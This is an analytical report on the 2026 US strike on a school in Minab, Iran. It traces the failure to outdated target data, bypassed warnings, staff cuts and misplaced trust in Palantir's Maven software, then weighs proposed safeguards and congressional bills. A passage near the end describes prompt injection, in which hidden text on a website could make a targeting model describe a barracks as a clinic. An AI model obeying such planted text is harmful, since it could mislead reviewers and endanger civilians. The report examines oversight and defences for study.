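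Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to at least 175. Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead, according to AP, and The New York Times wrote on 11 March that Iranian officials had put the toll at 175 or more. In April the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the figure from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and its upper estimate is 168, according to AP.

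### What each reviewer could have seen

The reporting makes it possible to reconstruct part of what each group of reviewers had available.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer could have seen | What the reviewer reportedly saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Changes at the site | Noticed them and recorded them outside the target database |
| Staff who reviewed the entry later | Newer satellite images, and the 2019 note if they could open the tool | Used imagery about seven years old and left the entry as it was |
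| Target developers | Newer images from the NGA, and public information about the school | Received the code for a military target and did not know of a school |
| Military lawyers | The same material, if they asked for it | Not public |
| Senior commanders | The results of a new check, if they had ordered one | Received warnings that the intelligence was years old |
| Civilian-harm staff at Central Command | Newer images and public information | Did not check the site |

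Only the 2019 analyst is known to have recognised that something had changed. Nobody seems to have had both the note about the building and the warning about the list. The commanders knew that the evidence was old but not what was wrong with it. The target developers were handling this particular site, but the warnings may not have reached them, and the code they received gave them no reason to doubt it.

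The target developers had the best practical chance to find the school. According to the New York Times, intelligence officers should use NGA material to update and verify old DIA data, and Central Command is responsible for checking what it receives. But information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had verified the data.

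Human reviewers also go over targets a final time in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to the former military officials whom Albergotti interviewed. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images taken at different times. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison here. The weakness of this procedure is that the software, which is good at finding changes, runs only after a person suspects one. A reviewer looking at a single old image of the compound would have had little reason to suspect a change.

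Military lawyers were probably in a similar position. They review the list that the target likely came from, and experts told Albergotti that anyone who identified a school would have had it removed. But the DIA's code gave the lawyers no reason to suspect that the target was a school.

### Civilian-harm staff and the no-strike list

By February 2026, the Pentagon had dismissed or moved most of the people whose job was to reduce harm to civilians. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of Intelligence and Technology"), reports, citing Bloomberg's September reconstruction, that the department had cut these teams by about 90 per cent and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team checked the Minab site before the strike.

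In 2025, Trump administration officials sidelined the Pentagon's plan to prevent civilian deaths, according to ProPublica. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of staff reductions and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to prove. American forces reportedly made nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. If each was on a separate site and a check took 45 minutes, ten people working 12-hour shifts could have checked them all in about six days, while one person would have needed about eight weeks. So only the larger team could have given the opening list at least a basic review before the war. But the larger team's members might have relied on the same database entry as everyone else. They would have helped most by looking for signs of civilian use in other material, such as recent images and local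 websites, which was closer to their job than to a target developer's.

The cuts also affected the no-strike list, the Pentagon's record of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. In 2024, Wes Bryant joined the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created at the direction of Congress, and led its work on assessing civilian harm. He told AP that the office's work on updating the list stopped when Hegseth reduced the office. He also said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there.

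The list was therefore faulty before the cuts, which removed people who were trying to repair it. AP does not report whether the Minab school was on the list. If it was, someone must have failed to check the target list against it, or ignored the match. If the school was missing, a check would have found nothing and might have reassured the reviewer, as happened with the embassy in Belgrade. A missing entry fits better with AP's report that target developers did not know about the school.

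### Did software choose the school, or fail to warn about it?

The claim that a machine proposed the school has no good source, although press and political attention turned quickly to AI. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* attributes the claim to This Week in Worcester, a local news outlet, which on 6 March reported findings suggesting that an AI program had flagged the school's position from archived intelligence. AP, CNN and The New York Times all had sources with knowledge of the strike or the investigation, and none reported that a machine had nominated the school.

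The evidence points instead to an old entry. Albergotti's sources said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance, and probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. They also said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Maven may still have displayed the school or ranked it with other sites. The Decoder reports that Maven, which includes Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not identify them. If Maven ranked the school, it probably used the same incorrect code.

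Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a familiar kind of human error. A week later, Albergotti's sources went further and blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists.

Albergotti concludes that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can and a simple internet search could have found the school. This is a reasonable argument for using software to search for signs of civilian use, but it does not show that the software in use in February would have found the school. Somebody would have had to connect it to recent images or public websites and instruct it to look for contradictions. Albergotti's sources also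 described how such targets normally come about, not this one in particular, and they spoke before the reports about the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings.

According to Bloomberg's reconstruction, participants in the investigation said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. That expectation is understandable, because Maven combines data from so many sources. If these staff saw no warning, they may have assumed the data was current, which would be a less familiar form of automation bias.

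Maven could have warned them only if it had the right data. To show the 2019 note, it would have needed access to the tool in which the analyst wrote it, and no public account includes that tool among Maven's sources. To detect the new wall, it would have had to compare old and recent images of the compound. A warning that the entry was old would have been simpler because it needs only a date, but that has to be the date of the image. If the software had used the date of the last review, each revalidation would have made the entry appear current.

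A warning from Maven about the age of the data might not have changed the outcome either. Commanders had received such warnings from other databases and decided to proceed. The staff who expected an alert and the commanders who bypassed one were probably different people, so both accounts can be true. A warning in Maven would have been most useful to officers working on individual targets, if they had the authority and time to act on it.

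Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. The published accounts support the claim about the software as far as the choice of target is concerned, and Palantir can fairly say that others maintain the database. But its reply does not address whether Maven showed the age of the intelligence on this building, or whether anyone had told users that Maven did not check how old the intelligence was. The Pentagon shares responsibility for both of these matters, because it decided how its staff would use the system and what training they got.

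Some coverage of the reconstruction exaggerated the role of software. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a partisan newsletter, put the whole blame on AI. The article's text is closer to the evidence, because it also lists outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts alongside too much reliance on AI. People compiled the wrong entry, reviewed it and ordered the strike. Some staff members seem to have thought that a program was performing a check that it did not perform, but Bloomberg does not report how many believed this or whether any of them worked on the Minab target.

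One Pentagon official who took part in the internal investigation told Bloomberg that the military had been confident in its intelligence, and that Minab had shown that it should never be too confident.

### The official position

The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. On 7 March President Trump said that, in his opinion, Iran had carried out the strike. Two days later he said he did not know enough about it and would accept the findings of the inquiry. Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target, had already indicated that the United States was responsible. By June, according to Airwars, the military had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Guard base.

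The Pentagon announced a separate investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. According to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional hearing on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). At a hearing that month, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, pressed Cooper on why the United States had not taken responsibility. Smith pointed out that in earlier cases the military had quickly acknowledged the mistake while it kept investigating how to prevent another. After the 2021 Kabul strike, for example, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

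In late June Hegseth said that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", and Trump said he had not read it. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July. About two dozen Democratic senators argued in a letter that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had received too little information and that he expected a full report.

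Trump accepted in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike. He also doubted that any report could be conclusive and suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. The report was still unreleased when Bloomberg published its reconstruction in September, and it seems to have remained so as of early December.

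By early July, the military had not begun the third stage of its damage assessment of the Minab strike, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that commanders would almost always order this stage after a notable strike, but had not done so for Minab. One source attributed the lack of an order to "damage control". In 2025 a similar DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

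A US official gave Cohen another explanation, that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be run by people who had no part in the strike. The official said the report then needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The argument for independence has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the incorrect code and would have been examining its own work. But the DIA could have assembled the images and records for the independent investigators without deciding who was at fault, and one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have taken place at the same time.

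Central Command also restricted access to what the investigators had learned from interviews with service members. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could see the details, although commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran and could have used that information to avoid another mistake.

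## What changes would give reviewers better grounds to reject a target?

Reviewers would gain most from recent evidence independent of the record behind the nomination, and from a rule that no target goes forward until someone has resolved every warning about it. Links to sources, a second source and smaller workloads would also help, but a command could adopt all of them and still check very little. Experiments on other tasks support some of these proposals, but nobody seems to have published a trial of any of them with targeting staff.

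### What changed in Maven after Minab

After the strike on the Minab school, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Analysts also get more open-source intelligence about civilian activity around targets. Staff now follow stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

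Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence before the war, and it now has functions meant for that. The school would have been a fairly easy case for these functions because it had a website and a painted sports field. The invented cold store would be harder, because a fish market in a small port may have no website. An analyst who saw no flag might then wrongly take that as confirmation that the building was a depot. An enemy could also set up a fake school website to protect a real depot, so a flag is a reason to check a target but does not prove what the building is.

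Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases; the agency that maintains an entry has to do that. If Maven flags a building as a school and an analyst drops the target, a planner who opens the building's entry through another program will still see it coded as a military facility. A command could require whoever confirms a flag to report the error to the agency. It is not public whether the new procedures require this, or whether a flag stops a target from moving forward.

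### Dates, and a block on stale data

The simplest change would be to show beside each claim the date someone observed what it describes. Software could then hold back any target whose evidence is older than a set limit. American commands already have to choose a cut-off date for supporting intelligence, so the software would mostly enforce an existing rule.

The effect of an age limit depends on which date the software uses. The newest item on the cold store is the November 2025 image, which shows vans and market stalls. The newest evidence that the building holds weapons is the informant's report from August 2024. In January 2026, a six-month limit on the newest item of any kind would let the target through because of the image, even though the image contradicts the nomination, while the same limit on the newest evidence of military use would block the target. The date of the last review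 is no use because every revalidation resets it.

The limit on how old intelligence can be also has to vary with the target. An observation of a missile launcher can be out of date in ten minutes, while a bunker may serve the same purpose for decades. A command that wanted to avoid delays could still set generous limits. Reviewers can also misread a recent image.

### What does a flag achieve if commanders may bypass it?

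Before the Iran war, senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence behind their target list was years old. A flag that an officer can dismiss with a click would not prevent a repeat, but it would give the reviewer a ground for objecting and leave a record that the officer knew of the problem. That record could matter a great deal to an investigator trying to establish whether someone consciously accepted a risk. Because flags leave this record, some commanders may prefer a system that raises fewer of them.

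A command could require an officer outside the team that proposed the target to approve each bypass and write down the reason. The reason would have to be specific to that target, or one signature could cover a thousand old entries. A total ban on bypassing would be impractical, since troops under fire may need a strike before anyone can obtain a new image.

Flags would also be harder to dismiss if they were specific. As far as is known, the warnings before the war did not single out the school. A flag on the school that showed an old and a new satellite image side by side, with the new entrances marked, would have given reviewers a reason to reject that building. The chemical-plant experiments support attaching the evidence to the flag, because people were much less likely to ignore an alarm that was often wrong when they could check it.

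Software can also prompt the user to help classify an object when its confidence in a classification is too low. The submarine display that Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB mocked up does this with a warning over the picture. The warning directs attention to doubtful cases, but it would not help when software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification, as the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program did.

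### Links from every claim to its source

If the claims in a summary link to their sources, a reviewer who doubts the words "in use since 2021" can click on them and see that the only source is a single photograph. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* includes an evaluation plan, not yet carried out, that would measure the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence to their sources.

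A system could do well on that measure and still mislead. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that language models sometimes invent citations. A real citation may also not support the sentence it follows, so staff would have to check some of the links by hand.

The display would also need to list the other items held on the same place, so that reviewers could see what the summary omitted. For the cold store, that list would include the November image even if the summary left it out. The list could be very long for a building in a busy city, but sorting it by date would put the newest images at the top.

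Links are probably useful mainly because other checks depend on them. On their own, they help only if the reviewer opens them and takes in what they show, which the students in Berlin did not always do.

### A second, independent source

Before the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts reportedly had to confirm each finding with two independent sources. In the example of a million people, adding one independent report raised the chance that a flagged person was a member from 22 to about 74 per cent, but a report that only repeats the first source adds nothing.

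The rule therefore needs to define independence. At a minimum, neither item should derive from the other, and both should support the same claim. A satellite image can confirm that a building stands at the stated coordinates, but it is not a second source for the claim that the building holds drone engines.

Some genuine targets are known from only one source, and under such a rule the attacker would have to leave them alone or keep watching them. Commands under pressure may also relax the rule, as the Israeli army reportedly did with a similar rule for Lavender.

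A command could have one language model, such as xAI's chatbot Grok, check summaries written by another, and this might catch a wrong date or an omitted caveat. Maven has had language models from more than one company. In a sworn declaration that Just Security describes, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war. Those workflows helped to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

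But if both models read the same database, the second can catch only the first model's mistakes, not the database's. Two models that read the code for the Minab school would both report a military facility, and their agreement would show only that they had read the entry correctly. A useful second check would start from different material, such as a new satellite image or a public map, preferably without the existing label, which could influence how the model describes the image.

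### A human answer before the score

Under this proposal, analysts would look at the intelligence and record what they think the place is, and how sure they are, before seeing the software's label or score. If they disagreed with the software, the case would go to another analyst. In the experiment with imaginary sick aliens, people followed bad advice less often when they answered first, especially if they were in a hurry.

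Analysts would still know that software had nominated everything on their screens, unless the command mixed in control files about places the software had not nominated, including known schools and markets. Analysts could then no longer safely guess "military", and the command could measure how often each one approved a building it knew to be civilian. If one file in five were a control, a team checking 100 files a day would review only 80 real nominations. The controls would also have to stay in a separate system, since one that got out could put a school on a strike list.

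Analysts in a hurry might type any first answer just to reach the score. The command could check its records for answers that were entered within a few seconds and changed whenever the software disagreed.

### Full reading of a random sample

A separate team could review all the material behind a random sample of approved targets to learn how often approvals are wrong. The first 12 days in Iran averaged about 460 targets a day. Reviewing 30 of each day's files, at two hours per file, would take five people working 12-hour shifts.

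Suppose 2 per cent of those targets, or about nine a day, were wrong. The team would find at least one error on slightly less than half of the days, and about four errors a week, so the command would soon know it had a problem. But each wrong target would have only about a one in 15 chance of being in that day's sample, so most would go through. The command could therefore use sampling to measure how well its other checks work, but not to replace them.

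A clean result can also reassure people too much. If the team read 300 files and found no errors, it could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 1 per cent. In a campaign against 13,000 targets, that could still mean up to about 130 mistakes. In Gaza, a favourable sample reportedly led the army to approve the wholesale use of Lavender's lists, but the people who checked the sample may have used the same records and the same loose definition of a militant as the system. A sampling team would need newer or different evidence to avoid repeating the system's errors.

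The command would also have to decide in advance what to do about a bad result. Brian Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, borrows the idea of an error budget from software engineering. When a service fails more often than an agreed limit, its developers stop releasing new versions until they have fixed the problem. Hudson wants Congress to set a similar rule for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation. A limit on the error rate in random samples could trigger a suspension before anyone had died. A suspension could cause problems of its own, particularly if the staff had forgotten how to work without the system.

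### A cap on nominations per reviewer

If a proper check takes two hours, a reviewer on a 12-hour shift can do six, and the software could stop sending nominations after the sixth. This cap would address the time pressure that made people in most of the experiments rely more on a machine. It would also force the command to choose which nominations deserve attention.

A command could easily defeat the cap by setting it at 200 or by appointing more reviewers who lack the language or the training. The cap also would not stop a reviewer from spending only 20 seconds on each of the six files. A cap on analysts would do nothing for a commander who has to approve several hundred targets in a morning, so the limit would have to apply to commanders too. Just Security observes that the American military tends to resist limits on the pace or scale of operations.

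The Brazilian proposal would record how long approvals take and how often people override the software. These figures would help enforce a cap, but they are ambiguous. A reviewer who rejects 1 per cent of nominations may have excellent software or may not be checking the nominations. Control files could help tell the two apart, because a reviewer who approved the known markets in them would clearly not be checking.

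### Why can't everyone see everything?

Some reasons for withholding sources are good. An informant's report may contain a detail that only three people knew, and if hundreds of reviewers can open it, one leak could get the informant killed. A command could withhold the informant's name but still show when the informant saw the drone engines, whether the account was first-hand, and how reliable the informant's earlier reports were. It could also give each informant a permanent code so that reviewers could tell when two reports came from the same person. For the most sensitive reports, a colleague with the right clearance could read the original and answer the reviewer's questions.

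Allies often share only the gist of a report and forbid the recipient to pass it on. The recipient can't fix this alone, as the Americans found when German intelligence would not let them question Curveball. The recipient could at least ask the ally for the date, the type of source and whether the same source has already supplied another report. If the ally refused, the display could mark the item as unchecked, and the command could decline to count it as a second source.

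More access also creates security risks. The Brazilian proposal warns that every database or tool a software agent can reach gives attackers another way in. One method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that a language model will read. Maven's additional open-source material could in principle carry such instructions. For example, text on a website could make a model describe a barracks as a clinic, or the reverse. The proposal recommends that material from less trusted sources should not be able to change how the software treats internal sources.

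The volume of nominations and reviewers' lack of language and imagery skills are harder to solve through better design. More linguists and imagery analysts would help, but the Pentagon has been cutting related staff. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, cites a report in The Intercept that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon also stopped developing a database of incidents in which American actions harmed civilians. The database could have shown which kinds of nomination tend to be wrong.

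Some outputs have no source that a reviewer could read. A model may score a person on thousands of weak signals, none of which means much alone. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB note that many decision-support systems have several layers, such as a neural network that feeds a set of rules. Both the individual layers and their combination need explaining, which they call highly challenging, but they suggest that users can at least check whether the result is plausible. A stricter rule for targeting would let analysts use such a score to decide where to look but not as evidence, so a nomination would need support from something a person can examine. Armed forces would lose some correct targets under this rule, and people who trust statistical prediction could fairly object that a well-tested score may be better evidence than one intercepted call.

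### The September hearing and the bills in Congress

Witnesses told a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This appears to be the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a bipartisan House body, can hold hearings but cannot advance legislation. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody testified for the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing offered little chance to learn what reviewers see on their screens. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin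 and Strawn, 2026) listed what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting.

The main bill that could make these changes is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets American defence policy. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have written different versions, and several senators have introduced their own bills.

| Text | What it would require | Stage |
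|---|---|---|
| House defence bill, section 1524 | An updated Pentagon policy covering AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on using force, with rules on traceability, training and human responsibility | The House passed the bill on 22 July |
| Senate committee's defence bill, section 1647 | Human responsibility for the use of force, review and testing of military AI, and a repository of incidents | The committee finished its draft on 10 June |
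| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, and audit records | Went to committee on 2 June |
| Senator Schiff's bill | Operators who assess outputs for compliance with the law, and tests with a realistic civilian presence | Went to committee on 8 June |

The two stand-alone bills are *S. 4656* (2026) and *S. 4697* (2026). Schiff's bill applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it may not cover a separate program that only proposes buildings as targets.

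The Senate committee's text comes closest to giving reviewers access to the source intelligence. It would require systems to keep records of the data and logic used to select a target, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Investigators could use these records after a strike, but the records would help a reviewer only if the display showed them beforehand. The text would also require the Pentagon to train staff to question and override the software's outputs.

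The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon but, as Hudson describes it, expressly covers an earlier stage, target development, where machine nominations begin. It would also close the gap in Directive 3000.09 on stand-alone nomination software. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive, so the policy may change even if the bill does not pass.

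None of the senators' bills specifies how much time or information a reviewer must have. Just Security asks whether people who validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgement, and doubts that approving a final output without examining the data behind it is meaningful control. It also finds that the bills do not address the pace of AI-assisted operations, so they include no cap on nominations or similar limit.

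The defence bill has had unusual difficulty getting through Congress. The House approved it by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. Congress usually passes a compromise version in December or January. As of early December 2026, none of these requirements appears to have become law.
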